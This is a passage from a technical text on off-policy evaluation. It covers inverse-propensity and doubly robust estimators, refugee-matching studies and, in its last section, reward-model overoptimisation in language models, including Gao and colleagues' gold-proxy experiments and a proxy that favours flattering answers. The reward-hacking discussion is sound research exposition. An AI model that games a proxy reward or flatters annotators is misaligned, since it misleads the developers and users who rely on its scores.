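If the decision depends on circumstances, w is the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action in those circumstances divided by the logging policy's probability of choosing it. If the new policy is deterministic, w is one over the logging policy's probability when the new policy would choose the recorded action, and zero otherwise. The expected value of the estimate is E_P[w f*], which equals J*(pi). The calculation uses no reward model, so there is no misfit.

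The doubly robust estimate, which statisticians also call augmented IPW or AIPW, starts from the plug-in estimate and corrects it with the predictor's errors on logged outcomes:

J_DR = J(pi, f^) + (1/n) × sum of w(x_i) [y_i - f^(x_i)].

In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) brought doubly robust estimation, an older statistical method, to policy evaluation. Its correction term estimates the total error, as an audit does, but uses the logged data.

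Suppose the log has 100 cases from the four-action example, and ten of them have x = 3. These ten have weight 10 and the others have weight zero. IPW averages the ten outcomes, which gives 3 apart from noise. The doubly robust correction is (1/100) × 10 × 10 × (3 - 4.8) = -1.8, so the estimate is 4.8 - 1.8 = 3. With ten noisy outcomes, the standard error is 1/sqrt(10), or about 0.32.

The effective sample size, (sum of w)^2/(sum of w^2), is a common summary of the information in a log. Here it is 100^2/1,000 = 10. For large logs it is roughly n divided by one plus the chi-squared divergence, and the divergence in this example is 9. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026), on choosing software tools from logged results, reports the effective sample size with each estimate and warns the reader when it is low.

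The standard error of 0.32 takes the ten cases at x = 3 as given. Another log of 100 cases might easily contain seven or thirteen, which changes the estimates even if the outcomes have no noise:

| Logged cases at x = 3 | IPW | Doubly robust | IPW divided by the average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.10 | 3.54 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 13 | 3.90 | 2.46 | 3.00 |

Allowing for this variation, the standard error is 0.95 for IPW and 0.63 for the doubly robust estimate. Dudík and colleagues show why. If past practice chose an action with probability p, the variance per logged case includes a term equal to (1 - p)/p times the squared true reward for IPW, or times the predictor's squared error for the doubly robust estimate. In the example these terms are 9 × 9 = 81 and 9 × 3.24 = 29. Even a poor predictor can therefore reduce the variance, provided its errors are smaller than the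 rewards. The estimates in the last column of the table are divided by the average weight, which is called self-normalisation. This works perfectly here because the policy makes only one choice, but in general it introduces a small bias.

Dudík and colleagues also tested the three estimates on nine public classification data sets with 214 to 20,000 cases. They treated each class as an action, revealed for each case only whether one randomly chosen class was correct, and estimated a classifier's error rate from this partial record. They could compare each estimate with the true error rate because the full labels were available. Their linear reward model fitted poorly, so the plug-in estimate had a large bias. IPW and the doubly robust estimate had essentially no bias, and the doubly robust estimate varied less. The conditions favoured these two estimates, since the logging probabilities were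 known exactly and no action was rare.

### New labels or old records

The next table shows how many cases each method needs to estimate the value of the policy that always chooses x = 3 to within 0.2 at 95% confidence. It assumes correct weights and uses the best-fitting line as the predictor.

| Method | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| New labels for the policy's outputs | 96 |
| Logged cases, self-normalised IPW | about 960 |
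| Logged cases, doubly robust | about 3,760 |
| Logged cases, IPW | about 8,740 |

One new label is worth at least ten logged cases here, because only a tenth of the logged cases involve the action the policy chooses. New labels are better when measurement is fairly quick and testing the outputs harms nobody. They are the only option when past practice could not have produced the policy's outputs. For example, a laboratory can synthesise a few dozen proposed molecules, and annotators can read a few hundred new texts.

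Logged data are preferable when a trial would take too long or put people at risk, and when past choices were random with known probabilities. The re-evaluation of refugee matching used recorded outcomes for similar reasons. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) applies both weighting formulas to people's judgements of language-model answers. The analyst then needs the probability of each logged answer under both the old and new policies.

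### Wrong weights

In practice, the weights may be wrong too. Let v(x) be the weight that the analyst uses and w(x) the correct one. For a fixed predictor f, the doubly robust estimate has an expected value of E_P[w f] + E_P[v (f* - f)]. Subtracting the true value, E_P[w f*], leaves a bias of

E_P[(v - w)(f* - f)].

This is the average product of the weight error and the predictor's error. It is zero if either error is zero everywhere, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. With unlimited training data, f equals f_inf and the predictor's error is the misfit.

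If the analyst in the example uses weights half the right size, the bias is 0.1 × (5 - 10) × (3 - 4.8) = 0.9 and the estimate is 3.9, so the correction removes half of the misspecification bias.

| Weight used at x = 3 | Plug-in | IPW | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

When the weight is twice its correct value, the doubly robust estimate is as far from the truth as the plug-in estimate, but in the opposite direction. With a larger weight, it is less accurate than the plug-in estimate. Combining two moderately wrong inputs often gives a better estimate than using either alone, but the formula does not guarantee this.

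Very large weights let a few logged cases dominate the estimate, so many analysts deliberately cap them, even though this makes the weights inaccurate. A standard cap is sqrt(n), where n is the number of logged cases. With 25 cases the cap is 5, and the doubly robust estimate is 3.9 on average. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Wang, Agarwal and Dudík, 2017) proposes a related method, SWITCH, which uses the plug-in estimate alone wherever the weight exceeds a threshold. With any threshold below 10, SWITCH would return 4.8 in the example. Both methods reduce variance, but they reintroduce misspecification bias at the outputs whose frequency the policy has increased most.

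Analysts have good reason to accept some of this bias, because a biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one with a huge variance. Wang and colleagues prove that when circumstances rarely repeat and the analyst knows nothing about the form of the reward, the lowest worst-case mean squared error any estimator can achieve is proportional to the average squared weight divided by n. IPW and the doubly robust estimate already reach this limit up to a constant factor. For the 100-step texts discussed earlier, whose mean squared density ratio is about 14,000, a million logged texts would have an effective sample size of only about 73. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the doubly robust estimate was usually competitive, but the plug-in estimate sometimes beat it by a wide margin. The analyst still cannot tell from the plug-in estimate alone whether it is the more accurate one.

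### Other ways in which logged data fail

Both weighting estimates need overlap between the two policies. As *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) points out, a log holds no information about actions that the logging policy never took. A logging policy that follows a fixed rule usually fails this requirement.

A small log can have the same problem by chance. With 20 logged cases, there is a 12% chance that none has x = 3. IPW then returns zero, which is obviously absurd, but the doubly robust estimate returns the plug-in value of 4.8, which looks like an ordinary corrected estimate. The analyst should therefore always report how many logged cases match the policy's choices.

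Reweighting also can't correct for unrecorded causes of past choices. Suppose half of all cases are easy and earn 1 more than the average for their action, while the other half earn 1 less. Applying x = 3 to everyone would earn an average of 3. But if staff chose x = 3 mainly for easy cases, which make up 80% of the logged cases at x = 3, the average outcome there is 3.6. IPW and the doubly robust estimate both approach 3.6 as the log grows. Random assignment prevents this bias, as does recording whatever the staff took into account.

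When nobody recorded the logging probabilities, analysts estimate them from the log. This adds a bias to IPW and relies on the assumption that no unrecorded cause affected past choices. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) notes this bias in recommendation systems. Small errors can also compound. If a decision takes ten steps and each step's ratio is 10% too high, the overall weight is about 2.6 times its correct value.

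Finally, the policy must be independent of the outcomes used to evaluate it, or the winner's curse returns. Splitting the log works here because the held-out half supplies real outcomes. With 100 cases, the split leaves 50 for evaluation, about five of them at x = 3, and the standard error rises from 0.32 to about 0.45. The predictor in the doubly robust estimate must also be independent of the evaluation outcomes. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) states that the estimate is unbiased if the predictor is fixed in advance or fitted to independent data.

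### Why the doubly robust estimate failed in the molecule experiment

Kajino and colleagues tried the doubly robust estimate in their molecule experiment with 1,000 training examples. It did worse than the plug-in estimate it was meant to correct. It overestimated the policies' value, mainly because its importance-sampling part, the weighted average of recorded rewards, was too high.

The likely cause is the weights, which Kajino and colleagues had to estimate as the density ratio between the molecules that the policy made and those in the sample. They fitted this ratio by least squares, as a linear function of the features in the predictor's last hidden layer. Refitting the predictor with these weights also brought little benefit, so they concluded that the weight estimation had not worked well.

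Better weight estimates from the same features might not have helped much. In the four-action example, weights from the closest straight line, 2x - 1, give a doubly robust correction of 0.24 + 0.30 + 0.36 - 0.90 = 0, so the estimate stays at 4.8. The correction is zero because the predictor's errors are uncorrelated with every linear function of x, including these weights. The output of a network like theirs is linear in its last hidden layer, so weights built from that layer also give a correction close to zero once the network has converged on the same data. The weight model should therefore use information that the predictor does not.

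### Choosing among the estimators

An analyst with logged data may have several candidates: the plug-in estimate, IPW, the doubly robust estimate, and versions with different caps. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2024), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, choose among them by a form of cross-validation:

1. Split the log at random into a training part and a validation part.
2. Compute each candidate estimate on the training part.
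3. Compute an unbiased estimate, either IPW or doubly robust, on the validation part, and record each candidate's squared distance from it.
4. Repeat over several splits (they used ten) and average the squared distances.
5. Choose the candidate with the lowest average plus one standard error, and recompute it on the whole log.

Noise in the validation estimate affects all the candidates similarly, but a biased candidate is still far from the estimate on average. Suppose the predictor in the four-action example is fixed at the best-fitting line and the analyst splits 100 logged cases equally. If the validation estimate is doubly robust, the expected squared distance from it is about 4.0 for the plug-in candidate and 1.6 for the doubly robust candidate. The method would usually make the right choice, though not in every sample.

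In tests on nine data sets, the method avoided the worst candidate and did better on average than two earlier selection rules. One of those rules, PAS-IF, tended to choose the plug-in estimate even where it performed poorly. Cief and colleagues suspect that PAS-IF is biased, and show that a biased validation estimate tends to favour candidates with a similar bias. A second predictor from the same model class would therefore be a bad choice for step 3. The method also depends on overlap. If the log contains no case at x = 3, a doubly robust validation estimate with the same line equals 4.8, and the plug-in estimate appears perfect.

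### Confidence intervals with synthetic data

Some analysts supplement a small log with synthetic cases. They train a generative model on the log to learn how situations develop, then use it to simulate the new policy. The model's errors can bias the value estimate, just as a predictor's misfit can. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) use real outcomes to correct for these errors.

The DR-PPI method splits the log into two halves and fits a generative model to one of them. The model simulates the new policy, and the average simulated return is the first estimate of the policy's value. For each real case in the other half, the method takes the reweighted real return and subtracts the average return of simulations that start from the same situation. It adds the average of these differences to the first estimate. The halves then swap roles, and the final estimate is the average of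 the two results. With correct weights, the confidence interval is valid in large samples even if the generative model is misspecified.

Mandyam and colleagues tested the method on simulators of stock control, sepsis treatment and a running robot (HalfCheetah), and on hospital records of potassium treatment. The last three columns give the widths of 95% intervals.

| Setting | True value | Generative model alone | Real data only, reweighted | Synthetic cases added without correction | DR-PPI |
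|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock control | -429 | -101 | 1,930 | 55 (misses) | 1,918 |
| Sepsis | -0.56 | -0.40 | 1.58 | 0.008 (misses) | 1.19 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,976 | 1,424 | 282 | 152 (misses) | 282 |
| Potassium | 0.746 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.008 (misses) | 1.19 |

Treating synthetic cases as real produced narrow intervals that missed the true value in all four settings. The synthetic cases reduced the sampling error but not the model's own error, just as more data did in the four-action example. The DR-PPI intervals contained the true value in 96 to 98% of repeated runs. They were clearly narrower than intervals from real data alone in only one setting, sepsis, and the stock-control interval was too wide to be much help in making a decision. A conventional doubly robust interval did far worse on HalfCheetah, where its width was about 5 × 10^31 because its learned reward model had failed.

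Mandyam and colleagues recommend computing both DR-PPI and a bootstrap interval from reweighted real data, and reporting the narrower one. This is practical, but choosing after seeing both widths could reduce coverage below 95%. They leave a rigorous rule for choosing to future work. They also cap large weights at a level that grows with sqrt(n), but their theory does not include the resulting bias.

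The intervals also depend on accurate logging probabilities. In the stock-control simulator, each of 11 actions had a probability of 0.091 under past practice. When the researchers deliberately misstated ten of these probabilities, the coverage of DR-PPI fell from 96% to 90% with errors of 0.01 and to 82% with errors of 0.02.

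## Refugee matching: a simulation with no possible gain and a re-evaluation on real outcomes

Refugee matching is one of the few applications where researchers have tested the same kind of plug-in estimate both in a simulation and against recorded outcomes. One team simulated a country in which no assignment of refugees to cities could raise employment, and the plug-in estimates of the gain were still large. The team that had proposed the matching then re-examined real employment records and found gains of about the size it had predicted.

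### The problem and the published gains

A resettlement agency assigns refugees to cities that can each take only a limited number, so the optimiser looks for the assignment with the highest predicted employment within those limits.

Bansak and colleagues fitted a separate boosted-tree model for each city. Boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Because families move together, they converted the individual predictions into the chance that at least one family member finds work, and maximised the average of that chance. In both countries, they capped each location at the number of cases it had actually received.

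| | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age refugees in the data | 33,782 | 22,159 |
| Test refugees, free to go anywhere | 919 | 888 |
| Outcome | Work after 90 days | Work at the end of the third calendar year |
| Observed employment | 34% | 15% |
| Predicted employment under the new assignment | 48% | 26% |
| Reported gain | 41% | 73% |

A second group built a tool called Annie MOORE for an American agency and evaluated it in much the same way, using a penalised logistic regression. According to Bastani and colleagues, the two groups reported gains of 22 to 75%.

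Both groups compared predicted employment under the new assignment with observed employment under the old one, so any prediction error that is the same for everyone becomes part of the estimated gain. For example, if jobs became scarcer after the training period, all the predictions would be too high and the estimated gain would be too large. Comparing predictions for both assignments would cancel such an error.

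### Errors that an assignment can exploit

Suppose a refugee's chance of finding work is the sum of a personal part and a city part. Every assignment that fills the same places then gives the same total employment, because the total always includes each refugee's personal part once and each place's city part once. A new assignment can raise total employment only if there are interactions, meaning that some refugees benefit more than others from a particular city. Bansak and colleagues give the example of French-speaking refugees in Switzerland, who gain more from a French-speaking canton than from a German-speaking one.

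A misspecified predictor can predict interactions that do not exist. In a made-up example, half of the refugees are highly employable and half are not, cities A and B have equally many places, and past assignments were random. Everyone's chance of employment is 20 percentage points higher in city A than in city B. The predictor is a logistic regression with one term for the refugee and one for the city, fitted to unlimited data.

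| Refugee and city | True employment | Predicted employment |
|---|---|---|
| More employable, city A | 0.50 | 0.521 |
| More employable, city B | 0.30 | 0.279 |
| Less employable, city A | 0.30 | 0.279 |
| Less employable, city B | 0.10 | 0.121 |

Logistic regression adds effects on the log-odds scale, where the same step changes a probability more near 50% than near zero. The fitted model therefore predicts that city A adds 24 percentage points to the more employable refugees' chance of employment, but only 16 to the others'. The optimiser sends the more employable refugees to A and the others to B. Predicted employment is 32.1%, but true employment is 30%, the same as before. The false gain is 7% of the baseline and is entirely misspecification bias. An interaction term would remove it here, but real data have dozens of cities and many characteristics, and analysts penalise most of the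 interaction terms.

The mistaken assignment does not lower employment in this example, but it would if the true interactions ran the other way. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (2024) argues more generally that maximising predicted employment is an easier problem than maximising expected employment, and that one cannot tell whether the solution to the easier problem will help or harm a given group of refugees.

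### A simulation in which no assignment can help

Bastani and colleagues built their simulation to resemble the American data. They drew each refugee's age, sex, education, English, origin and arrival date from the published frequencies, and assigned refugees at random to 43 locations in the observed proportions. The probability of employment was the average of a personal part and a location part. The personal part was complicated because it came from a random forest, but it did not interact with location, so no feasible assignment could change expected employment when every location was full.

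They trained each predictor on 33,000 refugees, then drew 1,000 new ones who were free to go anywhere, optimised their assignment and recorded its estimated value. They did this 250 times for each of three model classes:

- LASSO is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. It included interactions between personal characteristics and locations, as in the Annie MOORE study.
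- Honest random forests use separate data to choose the splits in each tree and to estimate the outcomes. There was one forest per location.
- Gradient-boosted trees, again one model per location, followed the method of Bansak and colleagues.

All three models predicted fairly accurately and were well calibrated on new refugees. Bastani and colleagues then evaluated each assignment with the model that had produced it and with 250 models refitted to resampled training data, as the Annie MOORE team had done. They show the results mostly as histograms.

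| Model class | False gain according to the same model | False gain according to the resampled models |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | Moderate | At least as large |
| Honest random forests | Moderate | Mostly gone |
| Boosted trees | Very large, around 60% | Smaller, but still large |

If about 34% of the simulated refugees found work, as in the real data, a gain of 60% is about 20 percentage points. IPW, which uses only the refugees who had been sent by chance to the chosen location, was right on average, but its estimates varied so much from run to run that an agency could have learned little from a single one.

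The table's ranking of the three classes is less reliable than it appears. Bastani and colleagues warn that with other settings LASSO and the honest forests were more biased than boosted trees, and that the resampled forests sometimes still had large errors in either direction. As they describe the procedure, the 250 runs drew new test refugees but did not retrain the predictor, so the spread of the results leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of training sample.

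### Which part comes from misspecification

Bastani and colleagues attribute the persistent LASSO bias to misspecification. The LASSO class cannot reproduce the complicated personal part, so each refitted model makes similar mistakes. They find no obvious misspecification in the other two classes. They think the bias there arises because the resamples overlap with the training data and share much of its noise, and they expect this bias to shrink with more training data. They attribute the extreme result for boosted trees to instability.

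The explanation for LASSO is plausible, but the resampling test does not establish it. Models refitted to resampled data vary around the original model, not around the truth. If an option's estimated value is a plain average that is too high, averages over resamples will be too high by about the same amount. A stable, correctly specified model would therefore also have repeated its error across resamples. The LASSO penalty could also have contributed a stable false gain, as in the ridge example.

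Because simulated refugees are easy to generate, one could separate the two parts of the error by scoring the same 250 assignments with a LASSO model trained on, say, several million of them. Bastani and colleagues did not report such a run. Their simulation shows a large total error for three common model classes, but only suggests how much of it comes from each part.

### The re-evaluation on recorded outcomes

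Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both groups before publishing it. Bansak, Ferwerda and Hainmueller, with three new co-authors, responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, using records from the American agency Global Refuge. The agency had placed refugees without family ties nearly at random, so the team could use the share of refugees sent to each location as the logging probability.

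The re-evaluation includes two main comparisons. The first used the original models, predictions and assignments from 2018, for refugees who arrived between late 2015 and the third quarter of 2016. The second used updated data for the whole of 2016 and Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which average over many possible sums of trees, weighted by a prior that favours simple ones. AIPW is the doubly robust estimate. Gains are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

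| | 2018 models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Observed employment | 33.7% | 34.2% |
| Gain, plug-in | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Gain, AIPW | 9.6 (-4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Gain, AIPW with local weights | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Gain, IPW | 14.2 (-0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (-7.0 to 15.7) |

The team also tried estimated logging probabilities, a procedure that assigns refugees as they arrive, and a version that merges small locations. Every estimated gain in the ten resulting combinations was positive, and in seven of them AIPW gave a larger gain than the plug-in estimate. The team concludes that the winner's curse does not explain the original results. Because the ten combinations reuse largely the same people and outcomes, they are not ten separate confirmations, but they do show that the result does not depend on one analytical choice.

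The plug-in gain minus the AIPW gain estimates the plug-in's error, which is more useful for checking the plug-in estimate. For the 2018 models, the error is 13.2 - 9.6 = 3.6 points. With the refugees, fitted models and assignment treated as fixed, the plug-in gain adds no uncertainty, and the interval for the error runs from -10.4 to 17.7 points. For the newer models, the error is -0.1 points, with an interval from -8.6 to 8.4. The point estimates show little or no upward bias, but the data are also compatible with a bias as large as the whole predicted gain.

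Local weights narrow these intervals. Ordinary AIPW weights use the probability that a refugee went to a location, whereas local weights use the fraction of the refugees now assigned there who had actually gone there. This removes the chance variation in how many refugees' actual and assigned locations match. With local weights, the interval for the newer models' error is -6.4 to 6.0 points, which excludes an error as large as the whole estimated gain.

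This narrower interval deserves some caution because small locations often have no matches. If a location takes 1% of 1,000 refugees, the new assignment sends ten people there, and the chance that at least one of them actually went there is only about 10%. Without a match, AIPW relies on the predictor's score for that location, and the interval does not account for any misfit in the predictor. Merging the small locations reduces the problem. With the 2018 models, merging raised the AIPW gain to 14.6 points (interval 1.4 to 27.7), compared with a plug-in gain of 12.5.

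### Whether shrinkage protects against the winner's curse

*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* suggests why no optimism was visible. The 2018 models limited the size of their trees, scaled down each tree's contribution and trained on random subsamples. These restrictions may have shrunk the differences between predictions, so that the models captured enough real interactions to produce a good assignment but underestimated the size of their effects. The true gain could then exceed the predicted one.

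For BART, the team makes a more formal argument. A Bayesian posterior mean is the expected true value given all the data. Choosing an assignment using only the same data adds no new information, so the posterior mean of the chosen assignment's value is still right on average.

Suppose three options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation 1. Half of the variance in the estimates is noise, so the correct Bayesian estimate is half the raw one. Halving all three estimates doesn't change which option looks best.

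| Factor applied to the raw estimates | Average estimate for the chosen option | Its average true value | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shrinkage) | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 (correct prior) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 | -0.30 |

Shrinkage can therefore remove the winner's curse or even reverse it, but the amount of shrinkage is exactly right only if the prior matches the real spread of values. The team acknowledges that the argument depends on a reasonable prior. The argument also assumes that the model can represent the truth. If it can't, the misfit remains as data accumulate, while the prior loses its influence.

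Shrinkage can even create false gains if it is stronger in some cities than in others. This happened in the ridge example, where refugees with poor prospects looked better off in the rarely used location. The 2018 study was open to this error because it fitted a separate model for each city, and the models for small cities were trained on few records. The newer setup used one shared BART model for the small locations, which should reduce the error because the model is trained on their combined records. The simulation is also evidence against the general claim that regularised models are safe, since all three of its model classes were regularised and all three produced false gains.

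The simulated boosted trees may still have been more prone to false gains than the real ones. They predicted a gain of around 60% where none was possible, while the 2018 models predicted 41% on data that probably contained some real interactions. If the real models had been equally prone to false gains, they would probably have predicted at least as large a gain as the simulated ones. Stronger regularisation in 2018 would account for the difference, although the real data may also have differed from the simulated data in ways that affect overfitting.

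### The medium-data problem

The simulation by Bastani and colleagues shows that the evaluation method often produces an estimated gain when there is none, so a reported gain of 40% is weak evidence by itself. They state that the simulation does not prove the real assignments ineffective. The re-evaluation adds evidence about the particular models and refugees, which favours a real gain. An agency deciding whether to try matching could reasonably act on that evidence, but it should not rely on the figure of 41%, because the weighted estimates leave the size of the gain very uncertain.

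The uncertainty comes from having what Bastani and colleagues call medium data, here roughly 30,000 refugees spread over dozens of cities. This is enough data for a predictor that looks accurate, stable and calibrated, but too little to check the policy on real outcomes. The predictor gives a precise but possibly biased estimate of the policy's value, and the unbiased estimate from weighted outcomes is too noisy to show whether the predictor's estimate is wrong. With little data, predictors are visibly noisy and few people would trust them, while with a great deal of data, weighted outcomes give a precise answer.

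One can work out how noisy the check is. Let N refugees go to K cities, with each city taking the same share p of refugees as in the past, and let v be the variance of the outcome. In the team's formula for self-normalised IPW, each refugee adds about v(1 - p)/p to a sum that is then divided by N^2. A city with share p receives Np refugees, so it adds Nv(1 - p). The shares add up to 1, so the total over all cities is Nv(K - 1), and

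variance of the estimated employment rate = v(K - 1)/N.

With N refugees and K cities, the evaluation is about as precise as observing N/(K - 1) refugees under the new assignment, whatever the sizes of the cities. For 1,000 refugees and 43 cities, this is 24 people, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 19 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the published variances show that the IPW estimates for the real assignments were about as precise as samples of 45 refugees for the 2018 models and 72 for the newer ones. AIPW reduced the variance only slightly for the 2018 models and by about 40% for the newer ones. Even perfect predictions would leave considerable noise, because each person either finds work or doesn't.

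### Data that would narrow the intervals

More records of the same kind would help, but slowly. A margin of 3 points with IPW and 43 cities would take about 44,000 refugees who were free to go anywhere. At the rate of the 2018 American test set, 919 in one quarter, the agency would need twelve years to collect that many records, and the job market would change in the meantime. With ten groups of cities instead, about 9,400 refugees would be enough, though the optimiser would have fewer possible assignments to choose from.

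A randomised trial is much more efficient because everyone in the treated group follows the new assignment. With employment near 34% in one group and 43% in the other, about 4,000 refugees in total would give the same margin of 3 points. Family members' outcomes are probably correlated, which would raise all of these sample sizes.

Switzerland has run such a trial. According to Stanford University, the authorities have been testing the team's matching tool, GeoMatch, since 2020, and roughly half of the asylum seekers in the pilot receive an algorithmic recommendation. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) analyses the first 2,000 cases with complete three-year outcomes and finds that the recommendations improved employment. Hainmueller (2026), in *Policies for Refugee Integration*, also cites a randomised trial of outcome-based matching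 as evidence that placement can raise employment within existing quotas.

The trial is much stronger evidence of a real benefit than any of the weighted estimates, but it does not confirm the predicted Swiss gain of 73%. The 2018 study fixed only the number of cases per canton, whereas the trial also had quotas for each national origin in each canton, which leaves less room for improvement. The American predictions are for a different country and for employment after 90 days instead of three years.

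The researchers could also use the trial to check the plug-in estimate by comparing predicted with actual employment among the cases that received a recommendation. With 1,000 cases in each group and employment rates like those in the 2018 Swiss study, the trial would estimate the true gain with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a bias as large as the one in the simulation.

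## Measuring the bias in language models trained against reward models

The outcome of interest in language-model training is usually a person's judgement of an answer. Training produces far more answers than people can read, so developers fit a reward model to a limited number of judgements and optimise the language model against its scores. Researchers measuring how misleading those scores become have mostly replaced the people with a larger model that can judge any number of answers.

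### From comparisons to an average score

Annotators see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a single score f and sets

P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + exp(-[f(a) - f(b)])).

A difference of 1 means that a wins 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. The reward model is typically a language model with an added output for the score. Developers train it to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

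Comparisons determine only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt would not change any of the comparison probabilities, so an average score can't be interpreted without a zero point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) sets the starting model's average score to zero. The trained model's average score is then a plug-in estimate of its gain over the starting model, because the same f^ is used to train the model and to measure the gain. The misspecification bias of this estimate is the average misfit over the trained model's answers minus the average over the starting model's answers.

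### Two sources of misfit

The first source of misspecification is the network, which may be too small or lack a necessary input. A reward model that is given a summary but not the original document cannot assess the summary's accuracy, however many comparisons it is trained on.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work through a small example in which the class of possible scores is too narrow. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model and instead uses the change in an answer's log-probability, multiplied by a constant, as the answer's score. DPO can therefore represent only the scores that some setting of the language model's weights can produce.

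In their example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the starting model chooses among them equally often. The language model has one adjustable number, which moves the scores of the first and second answers by equal amounts in opposite directions. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and are unlimited, but nearly all of them compare the first answer with the third. Fitting those comparisons raises the first answer's score and therefore lowers the second's, even though the second answer is the best. With a constant of 10, the average score rises by 0.07 while the true reward falls by 0.03. If the data compared all three pairs equally often, the fit would move in the right direction. As with the straight line in the four-action example, the best fit under a misspecified class depends on the data distribution.

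The second source of misfit is the Bradley-Terry form. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No single set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If each pair is equally common in the data, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. But a model that always answers A would win 67% of the time against one that always answers B, and 33% against one that always answers C.

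A mixture of annotators can cause misfit even without a cycle. Suppose 60% of annotators score a flattering answer 2 points above a plain one, while the other 40% score it 4 points below. On average, annotators score the flattering answer 0.4 points lower. But it wins 54% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on unlimited data scores it 0.14 points higher. Because the model reproduces the win rate exactly, a test on held-out comparisons would not reveal the error. The error arises because a comparison records which answer won but not how strongly the annotator felt. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, likewise attribute the gap between proxy and true reward to merging diverse values into a single number.

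### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues applied the known-truth design to language models. They used a large "gold" reward model to define f* and label pairs of answers, fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to these labels, and then optimised against the proxies. The average proxy reward minus the average gold reward is the total error of the plug-in estimate.

The horizontal axis of the usual plot is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the trained model's answers, with the starting model's distribution in place of P. The two distributions are similar when the labelled answers come from the starting model. Best-of-n, a simple way to optimise, samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The usual formula for its divergence is log n - (n - 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

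| Element | Gao and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|
| Gold model | 6 billion parameters |
| Proxy models | 3 million to 3 billion parameters |
| Language model | 1.2 billion parameters, with some runs at 6 billion |
| Labels | 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of them held out |
| Labelling rule | The answer with the higher gold score always wins |
| Optimisers | Best-of-n and reinforcement learning |

With d as the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score followed

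best-of-n: d(alpha - beta d)

reinforcement learning: d(alpha - beta log d),

where alpha and beta depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and then fall, a pattern known as overoptimisation. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = alpha/(2 beta) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

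They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, although it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. The plug-in estimate was therefore harder to predict than the true value.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. The effect of the number of labelled comparisons was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more labels helped, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Four times as many labels helped substantially, but going through the same labels four times instead of once changed nothing. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

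### A wrong estimate and a worse policy

A gap between the curves shows that the estimate is wrong, and it usually appears before the gold curve shows that training has made the policy worse. The following example uses the best-of-n formula with made-up coefficients alpha = 0.6 and beta = 0.15, and a proxy score of 0.7d.

| Divergence | Proxy score | Gold score | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
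| 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 0.45 | 1.65 |
| 16 | 2.80 | 0 | 2.80 |

The policy improves between divergences of 1 and 4, but the error more than triples. A developer who stops at the peak has the best policy available from this proxy, but the estimate of its gain is still more than twice the real gain.

The error can also start negative. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible answers, where the true reward is the probability that an answer is acceptable. The proxy is 60% true reward and 40% spurious feature.

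| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Spurious feature | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

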